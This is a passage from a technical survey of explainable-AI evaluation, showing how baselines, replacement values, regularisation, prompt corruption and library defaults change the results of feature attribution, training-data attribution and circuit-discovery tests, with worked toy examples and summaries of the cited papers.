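Both tests need a replacement value, which is a baseline separate from any baseline in the explainer. For example, $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ outputs 9 at $(3, 2)$. If the test sets deleted features to 0, deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and deleting $x_2$ lowers it by 6, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first. If the test sets them to 2, deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and deleting $x_2$ changes nothing because $x_2$ is already 2, so the best ranking puts $x_1$ first.

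| Replacement value | Ranked first | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 0 | $x_2$ | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | $x_1$ | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 17 | 17 | 0 |

For any linear model with weights $w$ and replacement values $b$, deleting feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. The best ranking orders features by these amounts, which equal the Integrated Gradients scores with baseline $b$.

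### How the test's baseline picks the winner

*Back to the Baseline* proves that with a replacement value of zero, four methods get the best possible scores on a linear model: the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, and RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks. For a test that instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature, the paper concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best, because they rank features by weight alone.

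This second proof has a sign error. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so in the example it raises the output by 1.5 when added to $x_2$ and by 0.5 when added to $x_1$. Altering $x_1$ first gives the lower deletion score, so the gradient's ranking is the worst possible. It would be the best if the noise lowered the features instead. The general conclusion still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights, not the input.

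The experiments used ResNet-50, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images. The 11 replacement rules included single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the rule. Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet-50 but less so on a vision transformer. Kim and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients. Rankings based on this difference also depended on the replacement rule in a comparison of 12 methods under 10 rules.

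*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows how easily someone could exploit the choice of test settings to favour one explainer. It compares three explainers on a classifier of handwritten digits, using a deletion test in which lower scores are better. When the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, the plain gradient scored best at 20.2, ahead of KernelSHAP at 23.9 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) at 25.2. When the test blurred the pixels instead, LRP scored best at 19.3, ahead of the gradient at 23.0 and KernelSHAP at 24.9.

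They also varied how many pixels the test replaces per step and whether it normalises the attributions first. This gave 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice. On small chest X-rays, each of the three explainers ranked first under some combination. On ImageNet, the gradient still ranked first under the settings chosen to favour its rivals, so not every result is open to manipulation.

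Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each explainer's rank over all the combinations. This makes it harder to report only a flattering combination, but someone must still choose which combinations to include. If the replacement values stand for different comparisons, the average also mixes answers to different questions.

### Images unlike the training data

The insertion rankings are steadier partly because insertion mostly tests the model on artificial images. *Back to the Baseline* measures how unusual an image is to a network by its distance from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. An insertion test therefore gives high scores to explanations whose first few pixels make an artificial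 image look familiar again, and those may not be the pixels that decided the prediction.

Deletion has a related problem, because scattered holes disturb a network more than one connected hole does. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, compared random pixel rankings with Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using a network's last convolutional layer. At first, VGG-16's score fell faster when they deleted random pixels than when they deleted the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, which would usually be taken to mean that the random ranking explained the model better.

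They then deleted pixels at random within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM or fully random deletion, so both the location and the scatter of the deleted pixels mattered. Explainers with speckled heatmaps, such as the plain gradient, therefore have an advantage in this test that is unrelated to faithfulness.

Filling the removed regions with realistic content can also give a correct explanation a poor score. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow highest, so the test removes it, but an image generator fills the gap to match the surroundings and so restores the snow. The prediction does not change, and the explanation scores poorly.

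*Back to the Baseline* instead proposes a replacement image designed for the model being explained. If $h(x)$ is the set of activations entering the network's last layer, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert h(x) \rVert^2$$

The search keeps the image fairly natural by changing only the phases of its frequencies, which control where patterns appear, and holding the frequencies' strengths at the dataset average. The same image can be used for every input to a given model, but a new one has to be found for each model.

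This replacement removed more information than the existing ones while keeping images closer to the training data. Some of the improvement follows from the design, because the researchers measured the remaining information by the size of the model's outputs, and the search pushes the activations behind those outputs towards zero. They present the replacement only as a better compromise, since the search may miss the best image. They also had no known correct ranking of explainers to check whether the new test chooses better ones.

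### Clues in the shape of the mask

The Remove and Retrain (ROAR) test avoids testing a model on unfamiliar images. Researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from every image and train a new model on the altered images. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels must have carried useful information.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the correct answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test blanks it out, but the new model can still answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the explanation gets a bad score.

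They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For one explainer, a network that saw only which pixels the explainer had selected, and not their colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the deleted area hard to recognise. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

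$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours were deleted too, the software solves the equations for all the deleted pixels together. It then adds a little noise (standard deviation 0.1) so that a network cannot detect deleted pixels from how exactly they fit the formula.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers twice, first by deleting the most important pixels first and then by deleting the least important first. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. One version of Integrated Gradients, combined with SmoothGrad, was the best of four related methods in one order and the worst in the other. When the neighbour average replaced the fixed colour, the correlation for all eight explainers rose to 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. Rankings with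 and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Users can therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time to test one explainer from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves some disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because an explainer can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding the most important ones. Agreement between two versions of a test doesn't show that either is right. Like a blurred baseline, the neighbour average hardly changes pixels in areas of uniform colour, so the test treats them as unimportant even if the model relies on that colour.

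### Correcting the model's response

Another approach keeps the altered inputs and corrects the model's outputs for them. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as showing a tumour. When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, the prediction changes to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible. This systematic shift, called missingness bias, affects LIME and SHAP as well as the tests used to judge them.

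They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs, $q_c$, and on the originals, $p_c$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model predicts "tumour" for 60% of original scans but only 20% of altered ones, the bias is 0.33. A value of 0 means the overall frequencies match, but individual predictions can still be wrong. The bias would still be 0, for example, if masking turned ten tumour predictions into healthy ones and ten healthy predictions into tumour ones.

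Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adds a small linear layer after it. The layer takes the model's class scores for an altered input, $z$, and returns $Wz + b$. Training sets $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction on the original input. Because the bias grows with the amount removed, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of removal.

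On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture did. Retraining did better on some datasets, including the brain scans. MCal also had an advantage in this comparison because it used a different correction for each level of removal, while retraining produced one model for all levels. With a single correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

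LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model also scored better on sufficiency, the loss of confidence when only the top-ranked features remain. But this test also removes features, and MCal is trained to restore the original prediction after removal, so the score could improve even if the ranking of features stayed the same. The explanations also describe the model and the correction together. In one medical exam question for GPT-4o-mini, the correction made the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) more important. That seems medically sensible, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on the word.

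### Searching for the best settings

Despite these problems, researchers have used such scores to tune explainers automatically. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, tuned the γ-rule of LRP, in which a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to positive contributions. They divided the image classifier VGG-13 into four groups of layers and tried six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 in each, for a total of $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations.

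They tested each combination with and without canonisation, for a total of 2,592 configurations. Canonisation rewrites a network without changing its predictions. For example, if one layer computes $wx + b$ and a normalisation layer then multiplies the result by $s$ and adds $t$, a single layer with weight $sw$ and bias $sb + t$ gives the same output. LRP passes relevance back through each layer, so merging two layers can change the heatmap.

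In the paper's words, "Each metric favors another parametrization", and the best-scoring heatmaps looked different from one another. A high $\gamma$ in the earliest layers was the only setting favoured by all three of faithfulness, localisation (how much of the relevance falls on the object) and complexity (how concentrated the heatmap is). Stability under small changes to the input also depended mainly on the earliest layers, while the difference between heatmaps for different classes depended mostly on the final layers.

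Canonisation also changed which value of $\gamma$ in the earliest layers gave the best faithfulness score. In separate tests with fixed rules, it usually improved the scores. Under the same αβ-rule, canonisation raised the faithfulness score from 0.25 to 0.33 on the network DenseNet-121 but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0.

These findings about $\gamma$ are averages over the settings of the other layer groups. Averaging can hide interactions between groups, so the value that does best on average may not belong to the best combination. Luck also inflates the top score in a large search. If all 2,592 configurations were equally good and their measurement errors independent, the top score would be about 3.5 standard errors too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller because the configurations are scored on the same images, and users can remove it by scoring the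 winner again on new images.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed grid with an evolutionary search. In each of up to 300 rounds, the search drew 100 candidate settings at random, scored them, and shifted the next draw towards the best ones. It tuned one value per layer of VGG-16 on 64 ImageNet images. Separate runs optimised faithfulness, sparseness (another measure of concentration) or stability.

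With the αβ-rule, tuned LRP reached a sparseness of 0.67, compared with 0.49 for untuned LRP. Its heatmaps also changed less under small changes to the input than those of any other method tested. The search had optimised both measures, so these results mainly show that it worked. The faithfulness results are harder to interpret because the paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but reports 1.46 for tuned LRP and 2.24 for LIME. It also states that tuned LRP beat every other method on all three measures, although LIME's average faithfulness score is higher.

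Tuning for sparseness produced heatmaps that traced the outlines of objects, while tuning for faithfulness highlighted broader areas. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the outlines may show how the model recognises objects. But the network was the same in both cases, so the outlines may instead result from tuning for sparseness.

### What tuning takes from the test

Tuning an explainer with a faithfulness test is circular when the test depends on the same choice the user is trying to make. For example, a user might be choosing between baselines of 0 and 2 for Integrated Gradients on $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(3, 2)$. A baseline of 0 gives attributions of $(3, 6)$, and a baseline of 2 gives $(1, 0)$. The first explanation scores better on a deletion test that replaces features with 0, and the second scores better on one that replaces them with 2. For a linear model, no baseline can score better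 than the one the test uses, so the user still has to choose a baseline, but for the test instead of the explainer.

Localisation scores rest on another assumption, that the model uses the object to make its prediction. Wang and Wang changed a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to every digit's score. This left the predictions unchanged, with accuracy still at 79.51%. An explanation based on the model's actual weights now correctly ranked that pixel first, but its localisation score dropped from 100% to 0%. Tuning an explainer for localisation would favour settings that hide a model's reliance on such a pixel, or a husky classifier's reliance on snow.

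Scores are more useful once the user has decided what question the explanation should answer. A doctor who wants to compare a patient with the healthy average can use that average as the replacement value in the test, then use the scores to choose the number of segments or a propagation rule. The test may still produce combinations of values that no real patient could have, but it at least makes the comparison the doctor wanted.

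Data with planted ground truth seems to avoid the problem, because researchers build it and know which features matter. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes using such data to tune explainers automatically. The benchmark has three artificial tasks, each with 20 features, only five or six of which affect the label. It compares SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and a new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradient to keep the directions that mattered most across the training data.

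This can expose failures that no choice of baseline would justify. In the task based on products of features, LIME gave 63% of its total attribution to irrelevant features, SHAP 50% and AGOP-IxG 40%. LIME's rank correlation with the planted scores was 0.70 in the linear task but only 0.23 in the product task, so settings tuned on a simple task may not suit a complicated one.

The planted scores for the relevant features still depend on a definition of importance. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam multiplies the gradient of the true function by the feature's distance from its average. One of the functions is $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$. If both features average zero, an input of $x_0 = \pi/2$ and $x_1 = 0.5$ gets planted scores of 0 and 0.5. The first score is 0 because the sine curve is flat at its peak. Integrated Gradients and the single-baseline Shapley value instead measure how much each term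 adds to the output, and both correctly give 1 and 0.25. The benchmark counts their ranking as wrong because it reverses the planted one.

The planted scores also describe the function that generated the labels, which may not be the one the network learned. The networks reached 84% to 92% accuracy on new data, and on the two nonlinear tasks they fitted every training label, including the random errors. They may have used irrelevant features to do so, in which case an explainer that correctly reports those features loses points. Katakam scores only correctly classified cases, which reduces but does not remove this problem. The planted shortcuts in text classifiers are safer evidence, because Bastings and colleagues first checked that each model had learned the shortcut.

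AGOP-IxG scored best on the artificial tasks but not on real data. In a remove-and-retrain test, it came last of the five methods on census income records and third on credit-card defaults. The methods' scores were within 0.01 of each other on both datasets, so this test gives little reason to prefer any of them.

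## Settings in training-data attribution and circuit analysis

Feature attribution explains an output by the parts of the input. Training-data attribution explains it by the training examples that shaped the model, and circuit analysis explains it by the internal parts of the network that compute it. These methods also need settings, and several of them raise the baseline problem again.

### Influence functions and the regularisation term

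Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for its effect on one output. The direct way to measure this effect is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. That takes one retraining per example, so researchers usually estimate the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics.

Removing one example $z$ from $n$ training examples shifts the trained parameters by roughly $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)/n$. Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters. $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient for a query $z'$ gives the change in the query's loss. Without the constant $1/n$, and with a regularisation term $\lambda$, the score is

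$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive score means that the query's loss would rise without the example, so the example helped.

The original derivation has $\lambda = 0$ and assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Inverting $H$ greatly magnifies gradients in nearly flat directions, and adding $\lambda$ to the curvature limits this.

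The size of $\lambda$ can change which example ranks first. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the query's gradient is $(1, 1)$. Training example A has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and example B has $(0, 0.1)$.

| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Changing $\lambda$ changes the quantity being estimated, so more computation would not make these rows agree. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that, to a first approximation, $\lambda$ pulls towards the trained parameters. With a large $\lambda$, the estimate therefore describes models that stay close to the trained one, much as a small kernel width keeps LIME close to the input.

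For large models, implementers must also choose a substitute for $H$ that takes less compute. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three, the simplest of which ignores curvature and uses the identity matrix. With that substitute, A scores 1 and B scores 0.1 in the example, the same ranking as with a very large $\lambda$. If the software also scales all gradients to the same length, as theirs does to limit outliers, A and B tie.

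### Scoring training-data attributions by retraining

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets $A_1, \dots, A_s$ of the training data, retrain the model on each and record its output $f$ for the query. They also predict each output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau$ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two lists:

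$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z'; \theta_{A_j})\big\}_j,\ \Big\{\sum_{z \in A_j} \tau(z', z)\Big\}_j\Big)$$

This test is less circular than a deletion test, because it checks the scores against retrained models and needs no replacement value. But it may require hundreds of retrainings, so few users have the compute to tune settings with it.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, used the LDS to measure how much the settings matter. They tested several versions of influence functions and the related methods TracIn, TRAK and LoGra. The models were a small network for handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-9 and the language model GPT-2. They varied one or two settings at a time and scored each combination with 50 retrained models.

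For one version of influence functions, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Good settings did not always transfer between tasks. Scores computed from the model after five passes through the training data did best on handwritten digits but poorly for ResNet-9 on photographs. In some cases a model saved later in training gave a worse LDS, which Wang and colleagues could not explain.

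The effect of one setting also depended on another. TRAK compresses gradients to fewer dimensions to save computation, and its developers had been puzzled that keeping more dimensions could lower the LDS. Wang and colleagues attribute this to $\lambda$, which TRAK sets to 0 by default. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, keeping more dimensions improved the score, so someone who tuned only the number of dimensions could have wrongly concluded that fewer were better.

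Their proposed way to choose $\lambda$ needs no retraining. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output for a query, and let $F$ be the average of $\nabla L(z)\nabla L(z)^\top$ over the training data, a common substitute for the Hessian. For each candidate $\lambda$, the user computes

$$t_k = g^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g, \qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}$$

and averages $\xi$, which lies between 0 and 1, over some test examples. The user then picks the $\lambda$ whose average is closest to 0.5.

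The theory only partly supports this method. Wang and colleagues prove that a close relative of the LDS still rises with $\lambda$ whenever $\xi$ is below a second quantity. Computing that quantity would require retraining, so they use 0.5 instead, a value chosen because it worked in their experiments. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In six combinations of dataset, model and compression, the chosen $\lambda$ generally did much better than 0 and was often close to the best. The method does not help choose other settings, such as when to save the model during training.

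Choosing a baseline in feature attribution leaves the model fixed, but removing a training example produces a different model, so the user must also decide what else may change. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) distinguishes an example's effect on a particular trained model, given the order of its training data, from its average effect across training runs with the data reshuffled. Examples seen late in training have more influence, so one from the last batch could rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

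Repeatable rankings do not establish what a method measures. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how consistent rankings of training tasks were across random seeds and saved versions of a model. Influence functions scored 0.85 and TracIn 0.80, but the paper notes that each can be repeatable while the two disagree with each other.

### Activation patching

Circuit analysis looks for a circuit, a small set of internal parts that carries out a particular behaviour. Its main tool is activation patching, which copies an activation (the output of one internal part) from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

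1. The model reads a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the software stores its activations.
2. The model reads a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the software replaces one part's activation with the stored one.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the part matters for recalling the city. A common measure is the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}$, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome":

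$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5. Most of the choices involved resemble ones in feature attribution:

| Choice | Common options | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | Random noise or different words | Baseline |
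| Replacement activation | Zero, mean, or resampled from another prompt | Baseline or background data |
| Output measure | Probability or logit difference | Probability or log-odds in SHAP |
| Unit | Whole layers, attention heads, neurons or connections | Pixels or segments |
| Number changed together | One or several | Summary technique |
| Direction | Restore a part or remove it | Insertion or deletion test |
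| Cut-off | How many parts to keep in the circuit | None, since an attribution scores every feature |

Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts to compare two ways of corrupting a prompt in the language model GPT-2 XL. They either added strong noise to the key words or swapped them for similar ones. The effect of restoring groups of middle layers peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with swapped words. Peaks were two to five times as high with noise, depending on the size of the group.

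A second experiment tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between words, copy the correct name to the end. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, and recommend swapping words instead. The same objection applies to noise baselines for images.

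The choice of which words to corrupt partly determines what the experiment measures. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda suggest that each choice traces different information through the model.

The choice of output measure can hide parts of a model that work against the correct answer. One head lowers the score of the correct name, so restoring it should reduce that name's probability. But the swapped prompt had already cut the probability to 0.03, so it could fall by no more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which required a fall of 0.027. The head missed this threshold when they measured probability, but they detected it using the logit difference, which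 can fall below zero.

### Parts that work together

Patching layers in groups gives larger effects than patching them one at a time. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects, respectively. They advise trying single layers first.

Restoring a part and removing it can also give opposite results. Suppose the output is $\max(h_1, h_2)$, where each head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Restoring either head in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so both seem essential, but removing either head from the clean run changes nothing, so both seem useless. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist for any number of parts above one, and that neither measurement limits the other without further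 assumptions.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study what patching one part at a time can miss. They analysed 185 runs of three language models for the kind of interaction that the connection between two parts makes hardest to see. In 171 runs, patching both parts made this interaction over ten times more visible, in mean square. Such an interaction need not be large. For one connection in GPT-2 small on the name task, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by a median of 2.6% of that effect's typical size. This is a good sign for that circuit, but the result covers only one connection, and Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory.

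### Testing a circuit

To test a finished circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's logit difference remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same procedure. It then retested the published name-task circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit difference.

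The original test replaced the outputs of whole heads with their means over prompts containing three unrelated names. Replacing individual connections between heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from a single other prompt rather than a mean, and when activations were replaced at every word position. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

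A circuit's score also depends on whether its logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after they are divided by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 85%, but dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. The original test averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) conclude in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extreme scores on single prompts mostly come from dividing by numbers close to zero, and seldom from a bad circuit.

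The replacement activation affects which connections belong in the circuit, as well as the score. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Setting this connection to zero breaks the program, so it counts as part of the circuit, but replacing its activation with one from another text changes nothing, so by that test it does not. Both answers are correct because the two replacements make different comparisons, as two baselines can. In the name task, zeros suit someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, while mean activations suit someone who only wants to know how the model picks the name.

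### How much discovered circuits vary

Patching every connection separately is slow, so automated methods estimate the effects from gradients. The most common one, EAP-IG, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient averaged over points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. It applies the idea of Integrated Gradients inside the network, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.

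Wu and colleagues show that EAP-IG can rank connections wrongly however many steps it uses. Suppose the input moves from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, and the output is $a^2 + 0.8\,b^2$ with activations $a = x^3$ and $b = x$. The first term adds 1 to the output and the second adds 0.8, but EAP-IG scores them 0.5 and 0.8 because it assumes both activations change at a constant rate. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the activation's actual change in that step and gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.8. When they drew new prompts from the same dataset, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

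Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times for three models and three tasks. The circuits they found had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. They also kept the prompts fixed and varied the settings. For one task on a small Llama model, replacing activations with means gave a circuit of 28 connections. Replacing them with activations from the corrupted prompt gave 16, and the reported overlap of 0.571 implies that all 16 were among the 28. Combining scores across prompts with the median instead of the sum gave 10, only three of which were among the 28. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this error rate cannot be used to choose between them.

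The evidence on whether rewording prompts changes the circuit is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, while Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits barely overlapped in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, and averaging over many prompts may hide such differences.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the largest test of settings. It combined options for seven choices, all taken from published software, into 15,840 ways of finding the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the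 second most common placed it in late layers. Holding the output measure constant, the most influential choice, only reduced disagreement to 59%.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. The median overlap between circuits was only 4%, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the overlap between a circuit of 10 and one of 10,000 cannot exceed 0.1%. Such pairs make up about 18% of the total. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement fell to 27%. That is still high for a question as basic as which layers matter, though the result comes from one task on a small 2019 model.

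The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion about circuits, as it can with pixels and segments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in several newer models. When the units were attention heads and whole layers, a median of 89% of the circuit for a single prompt also belonged to the task's general circuit. But removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the units were single neurons, the overlap fell to 4% and the difference rose to 29 points. A researcher using the larger units would conclude that the model has stable, general-purpose machinery, while one using neurons would conclude that it has specialised parts that change from prompt to prompt.

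The scoring method also affected the circuits. For the same task, EAP-IG and a method based on relevance propagation found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

Some circuits are much more repeatable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things in four language models. With the other settings fixed, circuits from three samples of prompts overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. The seed that selected the prompts was also the least influential of the seven choices in Mahale's grid, and fixing it reduced disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points.

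## What packaged explainers decide for the user

Most users install a library and call one function rather than making each of the choices described so far. The library's defaults supply any settings they leave out.

### One call in shap, lime and Captum

The main call in the Python package shap takes a model and, usually, a table of background rows, which it uses for the marginal value function. According to SHAP's documentation, the default algorithm, "auto", selects one of seven estimation methods to suit the model and the data. KernelSHAP is not among the seven. Scores are in the model's own output units unless the user asks for log-odds. In the earlier logistic example, the choice between those scales determined whether the first or the third feature ranked higher.

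Tessl, a site that catalogues software packages, lists a default budget of 500 evaluations for the permutation method in shap 0.48.0. With $d$ features, one random feature order and its reverse take about $2d$ evaluations, so the budget covers 12 such pairs for 20 features but only two for 100. For the same method, the R function *permshap* computes exact scores for up to eight features and otherwise samples until the scores are precise enough. By default, it limits the background to 200 rows.

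For tables, the lime package uses the defaults mentioned earlier, four bins and a kernel width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, a perturbation that differs from the input in every feature then gets a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2 \times 0.75^2\, d}\right) = e^{-0.89} \approx 0.41$$

however many features there are. The most distant perturbations count 41% as much as a copy of the input, so the default explanation is much less local than LIME's name suggests.

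Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page lists an all-zero baseline and 50 steps as the defaults. Captum approximates the integral with the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces the steps unevenly to reduce error. It also multiplies each average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, but the user can turn this off. For the rectangle $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(4, 3)$, both features score 6 with the multiplication, but 1.5 and 2 without it. Captum runs the completeness check only if the user requests it.

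### One method, several implementations

Other libraries implement Integrated Gradients with different defaults. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* introduced one of them, Zennit, in 2021, mainly to make propagation rules easier to use. Zennit's documentation gives a default of 20 steps, as does PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients*. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, and its example has 50 steps. The earlier function $1 - e^{-5x}$, whose exact score between 0 and 1 is 0.993, shows how much these differences can matter:

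| Library | Steps | Rule for the integral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 50 | Gauss–Legendre | 0.993 |
| Xplique | 50 | Trapezoidal | 0.994 |
| Zennit | 20 | Gradient at the end of each step | 0.874 |
| Zennit | 50 | Gradient at the end of each step | 0.944 |

With more steps, all four scores would converge. Captum, Zennit and PnPXAI also share a default baseline of zero. This makes their results comparable, but zero scored lowest of the three baselines for the straight-line path in Kim and colleagues' test on photographs.

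A less noticeable difference is that the first "noisy" copy in Zennit's SmoothGrad is always the unaltered input, as Zennit's *Using Attributors* explains. For the cubic $x^3 - 3x$ at $x = 0$ with a noise level of 1, the smoothed gradient should average 0. With Zennit's default of 20 copies, it averages −0.15 because one copy always contributes the plain gradient of −3.

Zennit's tutorial and reference page contradict each other on what occlusion hides by default. According to the tutorial, it hides everything inside the sliding window, but according to the reference page, it hides everything outside. For $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, hiding one feature at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.4, while keeping one feature at a time leaves outputs of 1, 1 and 0.4. Feature $x_3$ ranks first by the first measure and last by the second, so a user who relies on the wrong page could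 read the result backwards.

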